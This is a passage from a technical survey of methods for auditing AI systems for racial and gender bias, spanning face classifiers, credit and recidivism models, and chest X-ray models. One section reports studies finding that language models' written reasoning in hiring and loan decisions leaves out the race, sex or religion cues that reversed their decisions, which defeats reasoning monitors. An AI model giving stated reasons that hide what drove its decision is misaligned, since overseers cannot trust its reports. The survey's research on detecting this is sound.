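The commercial services' labels depended on the apparent sex of the face. On the fitted trend, Clarifai's service attached "secretary" to feminine versions about 75% more often than to masculine ones, and Google's attached "nurse" about 16% more often. Racial cues in the face generally had less effect, and not always in the expected direction. IBM's service used "scientist" more often for the Black versions, while Clarifai's used "physician" more often for the white ones. No Amazon label changed enough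 with race to appear in the results. These tests do not show whether skin tone causes errors in classifying sex.

Artefacts in the generated faces are a more serious problem for Balakrishnan's experiment. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings to recognise her as a woman, which would hide any difficulty it had with her skin tone. The raters had not recorded earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. The generator also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. That probably explains why long-haired men were not misclassified more often, but the regression could adjust for beards because the raters had recorded facial hair.

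The generator also tended to produce white-looking faces because its training photographs were mostly of white people. Balakrishnan and colleagues admit that they could not tell which kinds of face it was unable to make. If many of the dark-skinned faces were in effect white faces with darker skin, the experiment could still measure the effect of skin colour, but it would miss errors caused by face shapes more common among Black people.

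Both research teams also worked for companies with a stake in the result. Krishnan and colleagues list IBM and Amazon among the companies that had released software for classifying people's sex. Both companies' systems had done badly on darker-skinned women in Gender Shades or its follow-up, so a finding that skin colour was not to blame suited them. However, neither team denied the disparity, and both described their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. The obvious missing test is for an independent group to run matched faces through current commercial classifiers.

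The disparity would still be harmful even if a perfect experiment identified its cause. If a system mistakes a darker-skinned woman for a man, the harm to her is much the same whether her skin or her hair caused the error.

Jung and colleagues showed that a model can become less sensitive to an attribute while the gap between groups grows. They trained classifiers to detect blond hair and tested them on photographs edited to change the person's apparent sex. With ordinary training, the edit changed the classifier's answer for 10.26% of images. A training method designed to make answers consistent reduced that share to 2.53%, but on the standard test photographs the gap between men and women with the same true hair colour rose from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points.

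The likely reason is that the edits changed features such as beards and jawlines but not hair length. A classifier could learn to ignore the edited features and still rely on hair length, which differs between the sexes. When the researchers also trained the model to depend less on features like hair length, the gap shrank. Passing a counterfactual test therefore does not show that a model's error rates are equal across groups.

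### Changing race in a face-matching test

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) applied the generated-grid method to face matching and found clear racial disparities. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the earlier grids. The team started with 100 random faces and made six versions of each, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (white, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of all 600 faces in the same way, which produced 10,200 images.

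The researchers made 48,000 pairs from these images. In 12,000, both images were meant to show the same person. The other 36,000 showed two different people of the same race and sex. Invented people have no true identity, so nine human raters judged each pair. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five to decide whether the pair counted as a match. They collected 555,000 judgements in total, including ratings of single images.

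All three research models tested were most accurate on white faces overall, and less accurate on Black and East Asian ones. One model did much worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when age changed. Accuracy was fairly similar across groups when the lighting changed. Every group had the same poses, lighting and range of expressions, so poorer photographs of Black or East Asian people cannot explain the overall gap.

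Liang and colleagues' result is compatible with the earlier finding about skin colour, because they changed everything the generator associated with race, including face shape, and tested a different task. Their result shows that racial appearance as a whole affected accuracy, but not which part of it did. Removing the hair from the images produced similar trends, so hairstyle is unlikely to be the main reason.

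The result also depends on the generator and the raters. If the generator made Black faces less varied than white ones, the faces of different Black people would look more alike and false positives would rise. Human ratings guard against this only if raters are equally good at telling people apart in every group. People tend to recognise faces of their own group better, and the researchers could not ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world, although the ratings were about equally consistent across groups.

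Skin colour may still matter in face matching. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) reports that, in a public set of photographs, established matching models did better on people with light skin and on people with redder rather than yellower skin. Confounders could explain both differences, but the difference by hue suggests that recolouring experiments should vary hue as well as lightness, which IBM's did not. The paper demonstrates this with generated faces, changing either hue or lightness while keeping the other the same.

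### Editing only the face in real photographs

Newer image-editing models can change a person's apparent race in a real photograph while leaving the rest of the scene almost unchanged. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a Google model to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people in six occupations. The versions covered five racial groups and both sexes, giving 480 images. They showed these to five vision-language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text.

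In one task, researchers showed a model two versions of the same photograph and asked it to choose who seemed to earn more, who seemed better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. They asked each question twice, swapping the positions of the images, and kept an answer only if the model chose the same image both times. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because models refused to answer.

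The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the more approachable. They chose Black women as the higher earners especially rarely, and white men often. When four of the models compared groups on income, they chose one group more than 90% of the time in between 59% and 79% of the pairings. But the prompt told the models to imitate how people in society might judge others, even if this meant using stereotypes. The results show that the models could reproduce racial and gender stereotypes when asked, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

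The salary task is better evidence of reliance. A model received a job title, a short biography and a portrait, then recommended a salary. The researchers paired each portrait with 50 biographies for the same occupation, which made 24,000 cases. Changing only the face could change the recommended salary. The effects were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who were not white. In other occupations the racial differences shrank or reversed, so the results do not show a uniform penalty.

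These results depend on the edits changing only race and sex. On average, pixels changed about six times as much inside the face as outside it. The researchers checked the edited faces with another AI model, GPT-4o, rather than with human raters. It identified the intended race and sex in 97.9% of those it examined. A similar check found that the expression had changed in 12.1% of images.

Changing a man's face to a woman's left his body and clothes unchanged, which might have affected the answers. In a multiple-choice salary question, the male versions received salaries 12.9% higher on average than the female versions. The difference was still 11.2% among images whose edited face matched the sex of the original person, so the mismatch explains little of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also have changed apparent age or other details, so a model may have reacted partly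 to a face that looked older or more tired, and not only to its race.

### A result that reversed on real faces

A test of image-quality scorers raises a concern about generated faces. These models rate how good a picture looks, and developers use the ratings to choose training images and to select the best of several generated pictures. If a scorer rates one skin tone higher, it can affect who appears in an image generator's pictures.

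Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested four such scorers. Xu made six edited copies of each of 54 generated and 210 real faces, with the skin 5, 10 or 15 units lighter or darker on the CIELAB scale. The asymmetry measure is positive if lightened copies scored higher than darkened ones and negative if they scored lower. In a second test, each scorer picked the best of four versions of a face, and Xu recorded how far the chosen skin tone shifted, in degrees of the individual typology angle.

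| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Shift in chosen skin tone, generated faces | Shift in chosen skin tone, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211 | +0.032 | 26.1° darker | none detected |
| PickScore | none detected | none detected | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| ImageReward | none detected | none detected | none detected | none detected |

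The scorers use different scales, so the asymmetries are comparable only within a row. An auditor who used only generated faces would have reported that LAION-Aesthetics strongly favours darker skin. On real faces, the asymmetry was less than a sixth as large and pointed the other way. Results from generated faces were therefore unreliable. Xu counted 12 comparisons between generated and real faces, three for each scorer. In four, both results were statistically significant and had opposite signs, and three of those four came from HPSv2. In the other eight, the effect shrank, disappeared, was never clear or, in one case, was clear only on real faces.

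Xu attributes the difference mainly to how the image generator renders different skin tones. That is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. The generated faces came from only three scenes, so something about those scenes could also be responsible.

On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave their highest scores to images close to the original, and lower scores to copies with either lighter or darker skin. This could mean that they are sensitive to skin tone, or that they penalise almost any edit. To find out which, Xu made placebo edits, which alter the image without changing the skin tone. One applied the same lightness shift to everything except the skin, another rotated the hues of the whole image without changing its lightness, and a third blurred the image.

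Shifting the lightness of the rest of the image lowered scores about as much as shifting the skin. The drop was 0.81 times as large for LAION-Aesthetics (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19) and 1.22 times as large for PickScore (0.91 to 1.62). The change in skin therefore cannot be the only reason these two scorers lowered their ratings. Without this placebo, an auditor might have mistaken a general penalty on edited images for a response to skin colour.

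The scorers did not penalise all edits equally. LAION-Aesthetics penalised blur about six times as heavily as a change in skin lightness, PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred images, and HPSv2 penalised none of the edits. The placebos also do not explain the small remaining asymmetry in LAION-Aesthetics, which concerns the direction of the change rather than its size.

The same check would have helped in the earlier experiments. When IBM's researchers lightened the portraits of 212 darker-skinned women, nine classifications changed from wrong to right. Some of those nine may have been borderline cases that any alteration could have changed, and a placebo edit of the background would have shown how many.

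Skin lightness is also only one part of racial appearance, and Xu makes no claim about race as a whole. Xu cites an audit in which Abdel Magid and colleagues varied people's entire racial presentation and found that ImageReward and HPS ranked white people highest. A scorer can thus respond very little to skin lightness and still rank racial groups differently, although the audit relied largely on generated images and its findings need checking on real ones.

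## Methods that explain a decision by its inputs, and how far they reveal bias

Changing one attribute at a time helps little when race isn't an input and a dozen other inputs each carry some information about it. Other methods estimate how much each input, or the information about race spread across the inputs, contributes to the output. Researchers developed many of these methods for tables of data, such as loan applications, and they work less well on photographs.

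### Stripping race out of every input

In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016), Adler, Falk and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect influence. An input has direct influence if replacing its values with random ones makes the model less accurate. Race has indirect influence if it affects the outputs through other inputs, such as postcodes. Randomising the race column cannot reveal indirect influence, because the postcodes still carry information about race. The researchers instead alter every input just enough that nobody could use it to predict race, and run the altered data through the model.

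Suppose a lender's model computes

$$\text{score} = 2x_1 + x_2$$

Race is not an input. In group A, $x_1$ averages 3, and in group B it averages 1, while $x_2$ averages 5 in both. Group A's average score is therefore 11 and group B's is 7, a gap of 4. The auditor subtracts 1 from $x_1$ for everyone in group A and adds 1 to it for everyone in group B, which moves both averages of $x_1$ to the midpoint, 2. Both groups then have an average score of 9, so the gap is gone.

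This proves that the whole gap in average scores came through $x_1$, but not that the model uses $x_1$ as a stand-in for race. Two applicants with the same $x_1$ and $x_2$ get the same score whatever their race. If $x_1$ is years in a job, the lender may count it because it predicts repayment, but the calculation would give the same result if the developers had chosen $x_1$ because it differs between the groups.

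Matching the averages is also not always enough, because the spread of values could still differ between groups. Adler and colleagues therefore match the whole distribution. With two groups, a person at the 90th percentile of their own group gets the midpoint of the two groups' 90th-percentile values, and likewise at every other percentile. Everyone keeps their place within their own group, and the data change as little as possible. The influence of race is the model's accuracy on the original data minus its accuracy on the altered data. Alternatively, the auditor can count how many decisions changed.

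An artificial example shows how this differs from scrambling. The researchers trained a decision tree on data in which column B was always twice column A, and the tree used only column A. Scrambling column B changed none of the tree's decisions. Removing everything that could predict column B cut its accuracy from 100% to 53%, almost the same effect as removing column A. A large indirect influence therefore means that the model's accuracy depends on the information in a column, though the model may not use the column itself.

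Adler and colleagues also trained a decision tree on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Under an existing scrambling method, neither race nor sex appeared to affect its decisions. But when they removed information about race from the inputs, 8% of the decisions changed, and when they removed information about sex, 13% did. These percentages do not show which group gained.

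A small influence is weaker evidence than a large one. The method treats inputs one at a time, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee that it removes all the influence, since several inputs together may still reveal race. It therefore works poorly on photographs, where a single pixel reveals little about a person's race, and matching each pixel's brightness between groups would leave the patterns that reveal more.

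A related method subtracts from each input the part that correlates with the protected attribute, much as Balakrishnan and colleagues separated hair length from masculine appearance in their generated faces. Adebayo and Kagal (2016), in *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models*, applied it to a European bank's credit limits for 400,000 customers and found consistently low dependence on sex. They scored each input relative to the most important one, so a low score does not show that sex had little effect on a customer's credit limit. They also warn that an auditor who cannot query the model has to train a substitute, which may not behave like the original.

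### Copying a black box into a readable model

Auditors often have only a list of people with their scores, some of their details and what later happened to them. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for this situation. It uses distillation, which means training a simple model to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one.

They train two readable models on the same people. The first, the mimic, learns to predict the black box's scores. The second learns to predict the real outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both add up a separate contribution from each input, and sometimes from pairs of inputs:

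$$\text{prediction} = c + \sum_{k} g_k(x_k) + \sum_{k < m} g_{km}(x_k, x_m)$$

Here *c* is a constant, and each $g_k$ can be plotted as a curve. If the mimic's age curve is higher at 30 than the outcome model's, the black box may be assigning 30-year-olds more risk than the outcomes justify.

The team first tried the method on scores whose workings they knew. One was a simple formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 recorded features, the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said it used eight of the 16 features in the published data, and that these did not include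 race or sex. The mimic gave no weight to the other eight, which supports their statement.

The results for COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, are harder to interpret. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported racial bias. Compared with the recorded outcomes, the mimic assigned too much risk to African Americans and to women, and too little to white people and to men. Tan and colleagues note that the outcomes may reflect discrimination, in which case this comparison would understate the bias.

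However, the mimic copied COMPAS badly. Its typical error was about two points on a ten-point scale, and more complex models did no better. The researchers suspected that COMPAS used inputs missing from ProPublica's data. If a missing input affects the scores and also helps predict reoffending, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. Their errors were correlated for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13), while the correlations for the other three scores were close to zero.

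Missing inputs can make a model appear to use race when it does not. In the lender example, an auditor whose data included race and $x_2$ but not $x_1$ would get a mimic that added four points for belonging to group A. The COMPAS result is therefore good evidence that the scores differed by race among people with the same recorded details, but weak evidence that COMPAS relied on race.

### Testing what remains after the other inputs

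Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), presents CONDOR, a statistical test developed with three co-authors. It makes this comparison for rankings, such as a list of job applicants. The auditor needs each person's rank, protected attributes and task-relevant features, but no access to the model.

1. The method measures how similar each pair of people is in their features, their protected attributes and their ranks.
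2. It removes from the protected attributes and the ranks whatever the features can predict.
3. It measures how closely the remainders are related, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It generates artificial protected attributes from the features alone, 1,000 times in the experiments, and repeats the measurement. The p-value is the share of artificial results at least as high as the real one.

The auditor also tests whether rank is related to race at all. If it is, but the relationship disappears once the features are taken into account, the influence runs through the features. If the relationship remains, Ferrara classifies the influence as direct. A ranking by the lender's score would be classified as feature-mediated, because race adds no information about the score once $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known.

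That result depends on the test including every feature the ranking used. If $x_1$ were left out, the test would indicate direct influence, for the same reason that the mimic would give weight to race. The test also assumes that nothing else causes both the protected attribute and the rank.

The researchers mixed a known amount of protected information into rankings built from real data. When they replaced the protected attribute with random noise, CONDOR correctly reported no influence, while two competing tests wrongly reported some. But on the COMPAS data, no method reported influence until the protected component made up about half of the mixture. The thesis counts these results as correct, although the researchers had built direct influence into the rankings. A test can therefore report no influence even when the effect is substantial.

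The final experiment used five public datasets and found a direct influence of race in the census data. However, the "ranking" in that data was the recorded income category, not a model's output, so the result shows only that income was related to race among people in the United States with similar recorded features.

### Explaining one decision at a time

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what counted against them, not how a model treats groups on average. Shapley values give each input a share of the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its players.

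The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected output. If $N$ is the set of all *n* inputs and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

An applicant from group A with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 5$ scores 11. If the two groups are the same size, the average score is 9, which leaves two points to explain. The applicant's $x_2$ is average and contributes nothing, so $x_1$ gets both points. Race gets none because it does not appear in the formula.

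The answer can change if an analyst adds race to the list of inputs and uses its correlation with $x_1$ to calculate the expected scores. Learning that the applicant belongs to group A now raises the expected score from 9 to 11, but only if $x_1$ is still unknown. Averaging over the possible orders gives race and $x_1$ one point each. Both versions are legitimate Shapley values. The first describes what the formula does, and the second describes what an observer could learn about the score from each fact. Anyone who reports a Shapley value for race has to state which version they used.

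Ferrara's thesis also uses these explanations to test whether a model treats groups differently. The researchers train a classifier to guess each person's protected attribute from the Shapley values behind their decision. If it guesses better than chance, they conclude that the treatment differs. This can reveal differences that cancel out in the final scores. Suppose one input adds two points for the average member of group A and subtracts two for group B, while another does the reverse. The groups' average scores are equal, but the classifier can still tell the groups apart by each input's contribution.

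The test would also flag the lender in the example, even though the same formula applies to everyone, because $x_1$ adds two points on average in group A and subtracts two in group B. The test thus detects group differences in the inputs that matter to a model, including legitimate ones. An auditor still has to decide whether it is fair to count $x_1$.

LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of one input, submits them to the model and fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It needs only query access to the model. For a photograph, LIME hides different patches and reports which ones affected the output. Its developers used it to show that an image classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them.

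### Heat maps and planted signals

A heat map colours each part of an image according to how much it affects the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Calculating the gradient normally requires the model's weights.

A heat map shows which pixels influenced a classifier's decision, but not which feature in them did. If it highlights a woman's cheeks, the classifier may be responding to her skin colour, her make-up or the shape of her face, which all occupy the same pixels. Recolouring the skin can help separate these possibilities.

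The wolf example suggests that explanations can expose a model's reliance on irrelevant features, and other demonstrations seem to support this. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by deliberately adding such features to training images. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave some images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For instance, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones.

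The researchers then checked whether each model had learned the planted signal. They took images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the signal and counted how many moved to the target class. They treated a model as dependent on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. This gave them a known answer to compare the explanations with.

They tested four kinds of heat map and two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much a model's output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. The other lists the training images that most affected a decision.

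Heat maps and the concept method could detect the planted signal when the researchers knew what it was and it was easy to see. Both were less effective for the blurred background. When the researchers compared explanations of ordinary images without the signal, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish a model that depended on it from a normal one. Heat maps also wrongly highlighted the signal for models that did not depend on it.

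The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw explanations and others saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been warned about planted signals. Among those who had been warned, only the concept method helped, and only for visible signals.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broadest version of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal signals the user does not know about. Its method for scoring explanations is one of several, and the paper acknowledges that researchers have no generally agreed way to compare explanations.

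Unlike most of these participants, an auditor checking for reliance on skin tone knows what to look for. But skin tone is spread across the face and varies with the lighting, so it may be more like the blurred background than the hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues did not test skin tone. More generally, an explanation can show no sign of a protected attribute even when the model relies on it.

### Language models that leave race out of their reasons

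Language models can explain their decisions in words. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some researchers hope to catch bad decisions by monitoring it. Hiring is a convenient test because an experimenter can change only the name on a résumé.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several models real résumés with names and pronouns that signalled race and sex, and instructed them in every prompt not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias in a simple version of the task. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from one company's description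 made little difference.

The researchers also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Even without names, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal activity to neutralise race, using data unrelated to colleges, which suggests that the models had inferred race. The colleges' prestige or location could also explain part of the gap.

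In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Researchers examined the 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision, and found no acknowledgement of race or sex as a factor in the model's stated reasoning. With only 63 cases, the true rate of acknowledgement could still be as high as about 5%, but even that would be far too low for anyone relying on the stated reasons to catch the bias.

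Karvonen and Marks suggest that the task may be part of the explanation. A model may need to write out the steps of a hard calculation to get it right, but it can screen a résumé without doing so, and the reasons it writes may be justifications after the fact. If so, the result might not apply to problems that a model has to work through in writing.

A single reversal can be due to chance, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently on another occasion. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore counted reversals in both directions. Suppose *b* applicants succeed only in the female version of their application and *c* succeed only in the male version. Chance alone should make *b* and *c* roughly equal. With *n* applicants, the effect is

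$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

The attributes came from a language model rather than the researchers: it read 30 sample applications and suggested what might sway the decision. Another process then wrote two versions of each application to test each suggestion. A bias counted as unmentioned if the difference in decisions between versions was statistically significant and the model being tested cited the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. Dismissing the attribute as irrelevant counted as citing it, but only repeating it from the application did not.

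They tested seven models, all from 2025, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications:

| Decision | Models with an unmentioned bias towards women | Models with an unmentioned bias towards racial or ethnic minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Loan | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| University place | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and none favoured men or white applicants. The attribute often affected the decisions of models missing from these counts as well, but those models mentioned it too frequently for the bias to count as unmentioned. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, cited demographic details far more than the others did. This made its reasoning more informative, but its decisions could still depend on race or sex.

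In one loan application, changing a single sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the finances were identical. The model didn't mention religion in its reasoning, but described the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and concluded that good credit outweighed it in the other. Across all 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in only 12.4% of the reversed decisions.

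To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes without mentioning them. The method detected 34 of these 40 biases. However, it can test only the attributes that the first language model suggests. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended attribute, and the team discarded 42% of the suggested attributes for that reason. All the job applications were for software engineering, so the preference for women might not hold for nurses or chief executives.

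*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) generated candidates with known qualifications and measured separately how much weight language models gave to those qualifications and to demographic details. The models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

A model's stated reasoning sometimes reveals bias, but not reliably. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was usually below 0.6, so one usually accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the other. An auditor who can query a model will learn more by changing the name in the input and running the model again than by reading its stated reasoning.

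### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that important decisions should not depend on explanations of black boxes. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) points out that an explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some decisions, and the user cannot easily tell which.

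Rudin also warns that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model works. For example, a model might use age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in American data. A simpler model built to copy it could then predict many of its outputs from race, giving the false impression that the original model used race. The same problem limits what we can conclude from the COMPAS mimic.

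For data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, and the results from Tan and colleagues support her. They compared their readable models with random forests, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to follow. The measure below is the chance that a model scores a random person who had the outcome higher than a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

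| Data | Readable model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Lending Club (loan default) | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Chicago police (shooting) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| New York police stops (weapon) | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Rudin's example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. Anyone who reads the first rule can see that it depends on sex, so people can debate whether it is lawful without needing an audit to establish that.

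Reading a model is not enough to tell whether it is fair. The lender's formula, $2x_1 + x_2$, is simple, but you need data on the applicants to see that one group's average score is four points lower. A readable model also doesn't help outsiders if the company keeps it secret, and companies have a commercial reason to do so, because a competitor could quickly copy a model with only three rules.

Photographs pose a more basic difficulty, because a readable formula needs meaningful inputs and the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin agrees that heat maps are a poor substitute. In one of her examples, the map showing why a picture might be a husky looks much like the map showing why it might be a flute. She favours networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. For example, a bird's head counts as evidence for a species because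 it resembles the head of a known example.

Unlike a heat map, such a network shows which examples a decision used. But a neural network still determines what counts as similar. If it matched a woman's cheek to one in a training photograph, an auditor could look at both and still not know whether the match was based on colour, shape or lighting.

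## Looking inside the model: medical images, and encoding race versus using it

Auditors with access to a model's internals can do more than study heat maps and alter photographs. They can record the model's internal activity, test whether it contains information about race, and change that information to see whether the output changes. Much of this work uses medical images. Hospitals have released large collections of X-rays along with the patients' self-reported race, and researchers can train their own models on these images and examine every layer.

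In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers on three large collections of chest X-rays and on a combined one. The classifiers wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often in under-served groups, including Black and female patients. These errors can delay treatment. Yet most radiologists assumed that an X-ray contains almost no information about a patient's race.

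### Identifying race from X-rays and scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that this assumption was wrong. They trained neural networks to identify self-reported race from several kinds of image and measured the results by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a network scores a random member of a group above a random non-member, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

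The table shows how well the networks identified Black patients, first among new patients from the same collection and then in other collections:

| Images | Patients | AUC, same collection | AUC, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 53,073 | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | 65,400 | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, Emory | 90,518 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
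| Chest CT scans | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 997 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 | not tested |

The team then tested whether race showed up in X-rays only because the groups differed in other ways, such as body weight. If so, those differences should have predicted race about as well as the images did, but they predicted it less accurately. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. For mammograms, breast density and age gave 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images.

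Bone density was another possible explanation for how the networks identified race, because Black patients have denser bones on average. The researchers removed the detail from the brightest parts of the Boston X-rays, where bone appears, and the networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96. Networks also identified race in patients with no disease, and they did so even when all their training images came from one machine or one hospital.

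Degrading the images did surprisingly little to stop the networks from identifying race. One filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine detail. Networks trained on the filtered images still performed well, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays. Blurring lowered performance more, to an AUC between 0.64 and 0.72, but the networks did better than chance even on images of four by four pixels. In most cases they did almost as well with a ninth of the X-ray as with the whole.

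These tests make it unlikely that any single suspected confounder is the main explanation. Gichoya and colleagues concede that several features together could be partly responsible, and they did not find out what the networks were detecting. They also cite an earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays that reached an AUC of only 0.66, and they think the way its network was trained may explain the low score.

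The result does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately, and did so poorly at other hospitals. The networks seemed to predict race through known confounders.

Gichoya and colleagues did not formally test whether doctors could identify race from medical images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. The radiologists were fairly good at identifying sex but barely better than chance at identifying race. A simple classifier using an X-ray model's internal activity identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. However,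 the classifier had learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice, so the test does not show whether doctors could learn to recognise race.

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that medical models appear to use their ability to recognise race, with different health outcomes as a result. Their main experiments don't establish this, because they trained networks specifically to identify race. This shows that the images contain the information, but a network trained to find disease might ignore it.

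### How an internal probe works

To find out whether a disease model encodes race, an auditor can attach an internal probe:

1. The auditor takes a finished disease model and freezes its weights, so that nothing in it changes.
2. The auditor runs X-rays through the model and records the activity in the last layer before the output. In a common design, this is a list of 1,024 numbers for each X-ray.
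3. Using patients whose race is known, the auditor trains a small classifier to predict race from these numbers.
4. The auditor tests the classifier on new patients. An AUC clearly above 0.5 means that the model encodes race.

If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of numbers for one X-ray, the probe and the disease model each compute a weighted sum of it:

$$\text{race score} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}, \qquad \text{disease score} = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

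The auditor chose the probe's weights, $\mathbf{w}$, to predict race. The disease model has its own weights, $\mathbf{u}$, and a successful probe gives no information about them.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that the race score is $h_1 - h_2$ and the disease score is $h_1 + h_2$. One patient's numbers are 3 and 1, and another's are 1 and 3. Their race scores are 2 and −2, so the probe can tell them apart, but both have a disease score of 4. The disease model uses both numbers that reveal race but does not rely on race.

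Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed how little a positive result can mean. They attached the same kind of probe to four networks and tested it on the Stanford X-rays:

| Network | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.79 |
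| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.67 |

The third network was not trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to detect race in them. A probe could still read race from it as well as it could from the disease models. Even random arithmetic preserved some of the information about race. When a probe can read race from a disease model, this therefore shows that the X-rays contain information about race and that it survives the processing. It does not show that the model learned to detect race, let alone use it.

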